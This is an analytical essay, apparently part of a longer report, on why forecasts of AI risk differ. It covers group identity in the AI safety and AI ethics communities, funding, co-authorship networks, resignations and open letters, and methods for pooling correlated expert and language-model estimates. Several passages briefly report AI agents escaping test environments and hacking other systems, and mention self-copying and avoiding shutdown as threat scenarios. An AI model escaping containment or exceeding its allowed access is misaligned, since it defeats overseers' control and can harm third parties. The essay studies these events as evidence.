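Two groups of forecasters moved their predicted dates for advanced AI sharply earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the project author who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW (2026) in *"I was seriously wrong"*.

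The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is the kind of evidence that should change a forecast. But the group already expected AGI early, so a careful forecaster and a loyal member of a worried community would both have moved their dates in the same direction. It would be more revealing if such a group pushed its dates back after a year of slower progress than it expected, or if people who had publicly called AGI distant brought theirs forward. The superforecasters' shift is closer to the second case.

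Forecasts still differ widely between groups. LEAP's experts put AGI in 2050, 24 years after they answered, whereas the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. LEAP asked in spring, before the mathematical results of the autumn, and its definition required a commercial product that most panellists would recognise as AGI. Neither seems enough to explain a gap of two decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions an old tendency among forecasters to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away, whatever the current year. The panel's 24 years fits that pattern, and repeating the question in 2027 would show whether the forecast stays at 2050 or moves later as time passes.

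### From capability to catastrophe

People who expected fast progress have so far predicted AI's abilities more accurately than people who did not. Many of them also fear catastrophe, but their accuracy about abilities does not necessarily mean they are probably right about that too.

Suppose a worried researcher accepts LEAP's medians for 2100, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. A sceptic puts the same risks at 0.5 and 0.2 per cent. If we leave out the middle scenario, and both give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and slow progress 80 per cent, their overall risks are 3.6 and 0.26 per cent. After seeing the results of 2026, both raise the chance of rapid progress to 90 per cent, and their overall risks rise to 9.2 and 0.47 per cent. They still agree about progress, but the gap between their estimates of catastrophe has grown from 3.3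 to 8.7 percentage points.

The conditional estimates from the 2022 tournament support the same conclusion. Even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters gave much lower estimates of the risk than the AI experts did, so correcting the superforecasters' forecasts of AI's abilities would not have brought them to the experts' view of the danger.

Evidence about danger has to come from how capable systems behave. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are closer to the dangerous autonomous behaviour that sceptics in the 2023 debate had wanted to see, but they do not prove that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If LEAP repeated its questions about catastrophe, the answers would show whether such events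 had changed anyone's views.

Panellists' written reasons could be even more useful than their numbers. Some sceptics thought catastrophe unlikely because they expected present methods to fail, and AI's progress in mathematics has undermined much of their case. Others always expected capable AI but thought people would control it, so this progress gives them little reason to change their estimates. If sceptics of the first kind keep the same low estimate but now argue that AI will be easy to control, they may be using the new argument to protect their old conclusion. The same check applies to worried researchers who expected models this capable to be uncontrollable. If most such models prove manageable, those researchers should lower their estimates, or at least explain why they now expect the danger to come from the next generation of models.

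## Studies of the research communities

Identity-protective cognition requires a group whose members depend on one another and treat a belief about AI as a sign of membership. AI safety has a community of roughly this kind. It is less clear how separate that community is from neighbouring research communities, or whether its members defend their beliefs because they belong to it.

### How the AI safety community recruits and works

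In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four of the AI safety community's activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

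They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity. She decides to work on the risks, takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers on the same forums. If she later decided that the risks were small, she might disappoint many of the people she knows, which is the kind of pressure Kahan's theory requires.

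The way people define the field may add to the pressure. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition of AI safety as any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers talk, partly because many of them define the field by catastrophic risk. On that narrower definition, a researcher who stops believing that AI poses a catastrophic risk loses the reason for being in the field.

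Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community maintains itself, but they do not test whether its members judge evidence unfairly. They also chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth. Most research fields have their own jargon, meetings and usual routes into a job, so a similar study of computer vision might find much the same. The imaginary student fits the selection explanation too, because she took the risks seriously before she had colleagues to please.

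### Money and labels

Effective altruists have paid for much of the field's growth. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt. Another major funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood is a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

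Much of the next funding for the effective altruism movement may come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, Dina (2026) expects listings by several AI companies to benefit the movement, though nobody yet knows which causes the newly rich employees will choose.

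A safety researcher may depend on donors who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously and whose wealth grows when AI companies do well. This gives the researcher a reason to call AI dangerous, but also a reason not to attack the companies. Group loyalty is hard to separate from financial interest here because a researcher's friends may also be their funders.

Labels can also turn a forecast into a sign of membership. When a researcher gives a P(doom) of 20 per cent, listeners may hear only which faction the researcher belongs to. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. An "accelerationist" wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and some accept the name, often shortened to "e/acc" for "effective accelerationism". *AI Risks* (2023) describes factions that use coded language and sometimes attack one another in public, but more often present their own view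 as the only one.

The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" are a poor guide to what people believe about AI. A doomer and an accelerationist can both expect AI to surpass people soon and disagree only about whether that would be good. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that the "doomer" canon also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

### Who writes papers with whom

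Research on AI's harms has two main traditions, AI safety and AI ethics, the second of which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures the distance between them. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

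One study labelled each author by the terms in that author's papers and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors with the same label. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, that share would have been about 51 per cent if authors had chosen collaborators without regard to label.

Some of this gap comes from the method. Two people who always write together have the same papers and so receive the same label, which makes co-authors look alike even if nobody prefers their own group.

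The headline figure also hides the middle of the field. Of the 4,564 authors, 27 per cent had used only safety terms, 22 per cent only ethics terms and 51 per cent both. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so the overall share is

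(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 0.831.

This matches the published 83.1 per cent, which is based on only two groups of authors. The calculation apparently either left out people who work on both subjects or assigned each of them to one group.

Another measure is the share of author pairs linked by a short chain of co-authors. The table gives the percentage linked within each number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
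|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller found that, at five steps, chains of co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were assigned at random. But the chains connected an even smaller share of pairs within ethics. At five and seven steps, ethics researchers were closer on average to safety researchers than to each other. The ethics side looks more like scattered small teams than a closed group.

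Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the two traditions depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the traditions. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write with many others, which is common in science.

Even a deep divide between these authors would be weak evidence about their views on catastrophic risk. The safety terms included "explainability", "testing" and "human feedback", so many of the safety authors may never have written about extinction. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because it shows collaboration more directly, but they acknowledge that people can influence one another without writing papers together. The network also contains no information about the authors' beliefs.

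### What each community's critics say

Critics of AI safety argue that its concern with unlikely future disasters takes talent, money and attention from harms that AI already causes, mostly to people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites several authors, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who also question the motives, values and scientific standing of claims about AGI. The most serious version of the criticism is that a small, well-funded circle has persuaded governments to worry about something nobody can test, which suits companies that like their products to seem all-powerful.

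Safety researchers can answer that a catastrophe would harm the powerless too, and that even a small chance of one deserves attention before it happens. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But this answer relies on the 1 per cent estimate, which the critics distrust. A better reply is that an argument's origins and funding do not show that it is false, and that some work serves both communities. Methods for explaining a model's outputs, for example, can help detect both deception and discrimination.

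Some critics of AI ethics argue that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to act on, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Ethics researchers can reply that harm often depends on who uses a system and on whom, in which case no change to the code would help and the remedy may be a law or a decision not to use the system. Some of their work is also specific, such as measuring whether commercial face-analysis software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

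AI safety researchers have also been criticised for building their own intellectual community outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. However, anyone can publish an objection on the field's online forums within hours, while a journal may take a year. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers document their work and share their materials so that outsiders can check it.

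Much of the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is about priorities. Two researchers could agree on the probability of every harm and still disagree about which harm should get research funding first. The separation between the two communities is therefore weak evidence that members of either one defend factual beliefs to protect their group identity.

### Different ideas of what counts as evidence

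In *More Is Different for AI*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt offers an alternative to the identity account by distinguishing two ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning, which he calls the Engineering and Philosophy approaches. People who take the Engineering approach learn from existing and past systems, and look for problems that are already serious or that are minor now but likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think more about what could go wrong in the limit of very advanced systems.

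Steinhardt says the engineering and philosophy approaches lead to very different predictions about the main risks. In his experience, committed engineers see the philosophers as "fundamentally confused and ungrounded", while committed philosophers think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. If so, the two groups could disagree about the value of the same paper even if neither was trying to please its friends. An engineer would set aside a thought experiment about a system that resists being switched off, and a philosopher would set aside a test showing that today's models don't resist.

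Different standards of evidence could divide researchers over the danger of AGI, but they would not by themselves make those who fear it expect it sooner. The scaling view rests on measurements of how models improve as they grow, so the Engineering approach should, if anything, favour it. The Philosophy approach has no obvious implication for dates, because a machine far more capable than people could be dangerous whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130.

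The two accounts can also both be true. Students learn what counts as evidence from their teachers, and they may also show contempt for the other side's methods to signal which group they belong to. One check, as in the 2023 debate, is whether people apply the same standard of evidence to both sides. A sceptic who wants experimental proof that future AI will be dangerous should want the same kind of proof before accepting that people will be able to control it.

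Another test for identity-protective cognition is how engineers respond to dangerous behaviour in real systems, such as the escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026. Engineers protecting a sceptical identity would be more likely to explain the behaviour away. Public statements can show that a response is possible but only hint at how common it is, because the researchers who speak up are not a random sample. Reporters notice a famous scientist who changes sides and ignore the many who don't, and people who think AI is neither advancing quickly nor dangerous have little reason to join the debate.

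### Hinton and Bengio

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. Two months earlier, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

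These changes are difficult to explain as group loyalty, because the two men had spent their careers on neural networks and now said that the result might be disastrous. They also spoke soon after a large jump in what models could do, as one would expect if they were responding to evidence. Hinton moved his forecast earlier and became more afraid at the same time, and the simplest explanation is that the earlier forecast was a reason for the fear. LeCun had a similar career and saw the same models but stayed sceptical, so belonging to the deep-learning community did not determine a researcher's view.

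Bengio and Hinton were too eminent to lose much by dissenting on catastrophic risk, and the AI safety community had good reason to welcome them. A young researcher who said the same thing in a sceptical department would have run a greater risk. The two have also known each other for decades, so their changes of mind are not independent observations. Their cases show that researchers can abandon the prevailing view around them, but they don't show how Bengio and Hinton would have judged later evidence against their new view.

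### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI that automates AI research. They wrote that progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" that progress. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

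The employees who signed the letter may not have been acting against their employers' interests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories requested tools for slowing down, not an immediate slowdown. Companies may also want governments to solve the problem the letter described, since none of them wants to slow down alone while its rivals continue. An engineer who signed alongside the boss took little risk and might have felt some pressure to sign.

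The signatories' reasons are more informative than their number. Dawn Song of Meta pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that progress kept surprising her even as she updated her predictions. Steinhardt's engineers would accept reasons like these because they rest on observation rather than a thought experiment. Leo Gao of OpenAI, however, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a concern that relies more on theory. The comments don't show what the signatories believed five years earlier.

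Resigning over a risk is a greater sacrifice than signing a statement about it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Some sceptics regard talk of extinction as advertising for powerful products, but Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". His denial is plausible, because accusing a company of recklessness two months before a share offering is unlikely to help it.

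Coxon quit Anthropic, but his colleagues apparently shared his view of the risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

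The case is stronger evidence against a simple financial explanation than against identity protection, because someone can give up a job and keep the respect of the people whose opinion matters most to them. The case also shows that researchers with similar fears can draw opposite conclusions about whether to keep building. A harder test of group loyalty would be the case of a safety researcher who resigned from a safety organisation after coming to think the danger was small, and lost friends over it.

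### Opponents who signed the same statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

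The list includes people who usually argue with one another. Nate Soares and Roman Yampolskiy, who both think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, signed it. So did Guillaume Verdon. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies him with e/acc under his online name, Beff Jezos. Émile Torres, who opposes the ideas behind much of the safety movement, also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, who had complained of a "doomer" perspective in AI Impacts' survey.

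This list shows that some people in each camp are willing to be seen with the other side, but not that the signatories agree about risk. One person might sign because they think AI will escape human control and Anthropic is building it anyway, and another because they think the danger is invented and Anthropic uses it to win customers and favourable laws. Dislike of Anthropic is enough to unite them, and may itself be a sign of belonging to a group.

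The statement is better evidence about people who fear catastrophe. Hubinger and Soares both take the risk of extinction seriously, but Hubinger works at the company that Soares calls unsafe. Safety groups also attacked a company whose founders may soon be among the largest donors to causes like theirs, so expected funding did not keep them quiet. This dispute socially divided people within the same belief cluster, which does not fit well with a theory in which each cluster belongs to one group.

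### Fast progress without superintelligence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) hold a combination of beliefs that falls outside the usual camps. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. For instance, a drug that AI discovers in an afternoon still has to go through years of clinical trials.

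One analysis charts opinions on AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. It groups many heads of AI companies with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both take the potential seriously and neglect the obstacles. These critics want to slow AI down because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. On this account, doomers and accelerationists both assume that the obstacles will not hold AI back, and neither group debates that assumption.

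Narayanan and Kapoor's position shows that people can believe in fast progress without accepting the rest of the cluster. They had already stressed the slow pace of social change in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, well before the mathematical results of 2026, so they do not seem to have simply found a new argument when an old one failed. They also say their view can be tested against whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They plan to test this repeatedly, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced in the first trial.

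Three authors cannot show how many researchers think this way. They are also founding an organisation around what they call their "worldview", which will need to hire staff and publish a newsletter. If agents begin to produce papers that the reviewers accept, the members' response will show how easily they can change their minds.

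## Combining expert opinions that are not independent

A government that wants a single figure for the risk from AI can average many experts' estimates, but the average will keep any mistake they share.

### What a hundred experts are worth

How much this reduces the value of a large panel depends on how closely the experts' errors correlate. If every expert's error has the same variance, s², and the average correlation between two experts' errors is r, then the average of n estimates has an error variance of

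s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

An average of m independent estimates has an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would do equally well:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this equivalence and called the resulting upper limits "remarkably low".

| Error correlation (r) | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit (1/r) |
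|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and another 900 add less than 0.1.

Recruiting different experts therefore helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. Fifty members of a community whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide as much information as 1.64 independent experts, and fifty more members raise this only to 1.66. Adding one equally accurate outsider to the original fifty, with errors unrelated to theirs, raises it to 2.64. This gain requires giving the outsider's estimate a weight of about 38 per cent, whereas a simple average of all 51 people would give it 2 per cent.

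Unanimity is also weaker evidence when opinions are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the model that generated their answers, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67.

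The formula covers errors that vary from question to question, but not constant bias. If every expert overstated every risk by five percentage points, the average would be five points too high however many experts took part. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) considers bias and dependence together, since either can make it better to consult one skilled judge than to average a crowd's estimates.

### Correlated beliefs are not correlated errors

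In the formula, r is the correlation between two people's errors across many questions. A survey that finds a belief cluster doesn't measure r, because it correlates two beliefs across many people. Field's survey, for example, correlates the belief that AIs will be tools with the belief that the risks are overstated.

A strong correlation between two people's opinions does not show that their errors correlate, because both opinions may be tracking the truth. If the true answers to a set of questions have a variance of 9, and two forecasters each add an independent error with a variance of 1, their forecasts correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, even though their errors do not correlate. A hundred such forecasters count as a hundred independent ones, but anyone who put 0.9 into the formula would conclude that they count as only 1.1.

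Published figures make this mistake easy. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between opinions, so they partly reflect what the experts got right.

When errors correlate, the formula gives the same answer whatever the cause. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert combines several cues, such as medical tests or past prices, and the correlation between the cues matters a great deal. Suppose one AI researcher looks only at benchmark scores and another only at spending on computing power. If the two series correlate at 0.8 and the researchers add no errors of their own, their forecasts will also correlate at 0.8, even though they share no source. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies another innocent cause, which is that experts have seen some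 of the same data. A hundred experts misled by one bad dataset are no more informative than a hundred misled by loyalty to their friends. The cause still matters for the remedy, because better data can correct the first group but may not change the minds of the second.

Nobody can measure r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for extinction, since that would require many past cases with known outcomes. The nearest substitute is to measure it on questions that have already been resolved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in general, which would mean that a hundred of them provide only as much information as three to nine independent ones. The correlation may be higher for forecasts about AI. Experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated the progress of 2026, so consulting people outside one community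 does not guarantee independent errors.

### Two hundred and forty-one models

Agreement among language models is a clear example of weak evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the equivalent range was 0 to 70 per cent.

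The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the published surveys, so their agreement is less remarkable than it would be if they had reached their answers separately. About 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and their median answer lies between the researchers' median of 5 per cent and mean of 16.2 per cent. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. An adviser who added them to a survey of researchers could be counting the researchers' opinions twice.

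Simple copying does not seem to explain all of the variation between models. Estimates rose from about 7 per cent for a typical model at the cheap end to 13 per cent at the expensive end, where models are usually more capable. The more expensive models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might have been trained on different texts or in different ways. Kauk suggests withholding the published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes.

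The models' agreement alone does not show that they are wrong, since they would also agree if the risk really were 10 per cent. Forecasting questions with known outcomes provide evidence that models' errors correlate. Spiro gave 568 such questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so together the three are about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. If errors on Kauk's question were equally correlated, all 241 models would be about as informative as 1.3 independent forecasters.

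Other tasks give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Three leading models from different companies chose correctly about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made them worth only 1.4 independent judges.

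Hossain and colleagues also found that a more independent panel can be less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models, including weaker ones, was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models. Someone who assembles a panel on AI risk could likewise make it less accurate by adding people who are independent but know little about the subject.

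Experts who consult the same AI models could also become less independent of one another. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro found no clear sign of influence after accounting for the movement of both towards the truth. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it does not rule out such an effect.

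### Averaging 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent

Anyone who does combine estimates needs a rule. The 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20 per cent among the concerned participants and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The arithmetic mean of these is

(20 + 0.12) / 2 ≈ 10 per cent.

Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 0.25, and 0.12 per cent is odds of about 0.0012. The geometric mean is

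√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173,

or a probability of about 1.7 per cent. The choice of rule changes the answer sixfold.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on an online forum, explains that the arithmetic mean is right when one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is which. The 10 per cent figure then means that the risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.12 per cent. The essay adds that decisions depend on probabilities, not odds. If a catastrophe would kill a fixed number of people, doubling its probability doubles the expected deaths.

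The geometric mean gives very low estimates much more influence than the arithmetic mean does. If the sceptics had answered 0.0012 per cent, a hundredth of their actual figure, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.17 per cent. This extra influence is sensible if people give extreme answers only when they have strong evidence, but dangerous if some people just write down tiny numbers.

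Two examples from the discussion below the essay show that the right way to combine estimates depends on who holds the extreme one. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the Covid virus and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same, but the person with the high one is foolish in the first case and the only expert in the second. Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these two people the worried researchers resemble, and a pooling rule can't settle that because it uses only the estimates.

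Each rule also has mathematical faults, which Elkin and Pettigrew describe in their survey *Opinion Pooling*. With arithmetic pooling, the result generally depends on whether the group's members update on new evidence before or after they pool their opinions. Geometric pooling avoids this problem, but its result can depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. Two forecasters may both put the chance of no rain at 50 per cent but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the rule treats heavy and light rain as separate outcomes, their pooled chance of no rain can rise to about 51 per cent. A survey that separated extinction from permanent disempowerment could shift the pooled chance of safety in the same way.

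Neither mean accounts for whether the experts had separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start with a 10 per cent probability and each finds evidence that raises it to 25 per cent. If they read the same paper, the combined probability should stay at 25 per cent. If their evidence is independent, each expert's evidence favours the claim by 3 to 1 and the combined evidence by 9 to 1, which raises the probability to 50 per cent. An arithmetic mean cannot reach 50 per cent because it always lies within the range of the estimates. Consistent with this, *Support for Geometric Pooling* reports that when experts share a prior, an arithmetic pool that gives weight to all of them cannot, except in trivial cases, match the conclusion of a Bayesian who treats their opinions as evidence.

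### Who is in the sample

The mix of people can matter even more than the rule for combining their opinions. In the next table, everyone in each camp gives that camp's final median, and the concerned camp's share of a large sample varies.

| Concerned share | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
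| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% | 20% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% | 20% |

An organiser could produce almost any figure between 0.12 and 20 per cent by changing the invitation list. The median, which people often choose because a few extreme answers cannot distort it, is the least stable when the sample splits into two camps. It jumps from 0.12 to 20 per cent when the number of concerned participants in a hundred rises from 49 to 51.

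A random sample from a list of AI researchers would represent each group in proportion to its share of the list, but the result would describe only the people on that list. The number of people who work on a subject depends partly on who funds it. If donors doubled the number of safety researchers, the average P(doom) in the field would probably rise, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

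Reporting each cluster separately avoids this problem. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a formal version, in which the pooled opinion is the whole range from the lowest estimate to the highest, here 0.12 to 20 per cent. This rule satisfies more of their conditions than either mean does. A government can also see from the range how much the experts disagree, which it could not see from an average of 10 per cent.

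A range is less helpful when someone has to act, though some decisions are the same at both ends. A cheap precaution that removed much of the risk could be worthwhile even at 0.12 per cent. A long halt to AI development might be worthwhile at 20 per cent but not at 0.12, so the range does not settle that decision. Analysts also have to decide how to assign people to clusters. If they sort people by P(doom), the clusters will differ in P(doom) by construction, so it is better to sort them by something else, such as co-authors, employers or answers to other questions.

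Asking for conditional estimates shows where the clusters disagree, but the combined estimate depends on whether one averages or multiplies first. A worried researcher might give an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2050 and an 80 per cent chance that AGI, whenever it arrives, would escape control. A sceptic might give 20 per cent to each. If both treat the two questions as independent, their chances of an uncontrollable AGI by 2050 are 64 and 4 per cent, which average 34. Averaging the parts first gives 50 per cent for each, and multiplying those averages gives only 25.

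Elkin and Pettigrew explain that this happens because arithmetic pooling does not generally preserve independence. In the pooled opinion, AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being uncontrollable, but a 68 per cent chance if it arrives by 2050 (34 divided by 50). The pooled opinion therefore links early arrival to danger, although neither researcher believes in such a link. For this reason, a survey should publish each person's pair of answers as well as the averages.

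### Giving more weight to accurate forecasters

Equal weights seem wasteful if some experts are better than others. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their performance. The experts answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, they give a range, such as one they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The method scores them on whether their ranges contain the true value about as often as they expected, and on whether the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. The two scores determine each expert's weight on the questions that nobody can yet answer, and experts who do badly may get no weight.

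Cooke's method does not depend on experts' reputations or friendships, which makes it attractive for a field divided into camps. But it works only if the test questions require the same skill as the real question. An engineer's ranges for the failure rates of known valves may show how well that engineer would judge a new valve, but there are no past human extinctions to test anyone on.

Arithmetic pooling has its own form of accuracy weighting, which makes the difficulty easy to see. According to a theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew describe, if the pooled opinion is to respond to new evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, each expert's weight must grow in proportion to the probability that the expert gave to that evidence. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance to AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters gave 2.3. Starting from equal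 weights, the experts' new weight is

8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) ≈ 0.79.

The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. If neither group revised its estimate, giving the AI experts more weight for better predicting AI's performance in a mathematics competition would raise the pooled risk from 1.7 to 2.4 per cent, an increase of more than two-fifths. That is reasonable only if people who are better at predicting AI's capabilities are also better at predicting its effects on humanity.

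In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so weighting the participants by their record should leave the average roughly where it was. Weighting also cannot remove an error that all the best forecasters share, and if they mostly come from one community, it could even reduce the effective number of opinions. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which judges make the same mistakes, as well as which are accurate. An expert panel could use its settled questions in the same way.

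### Asking how strong the evidence is

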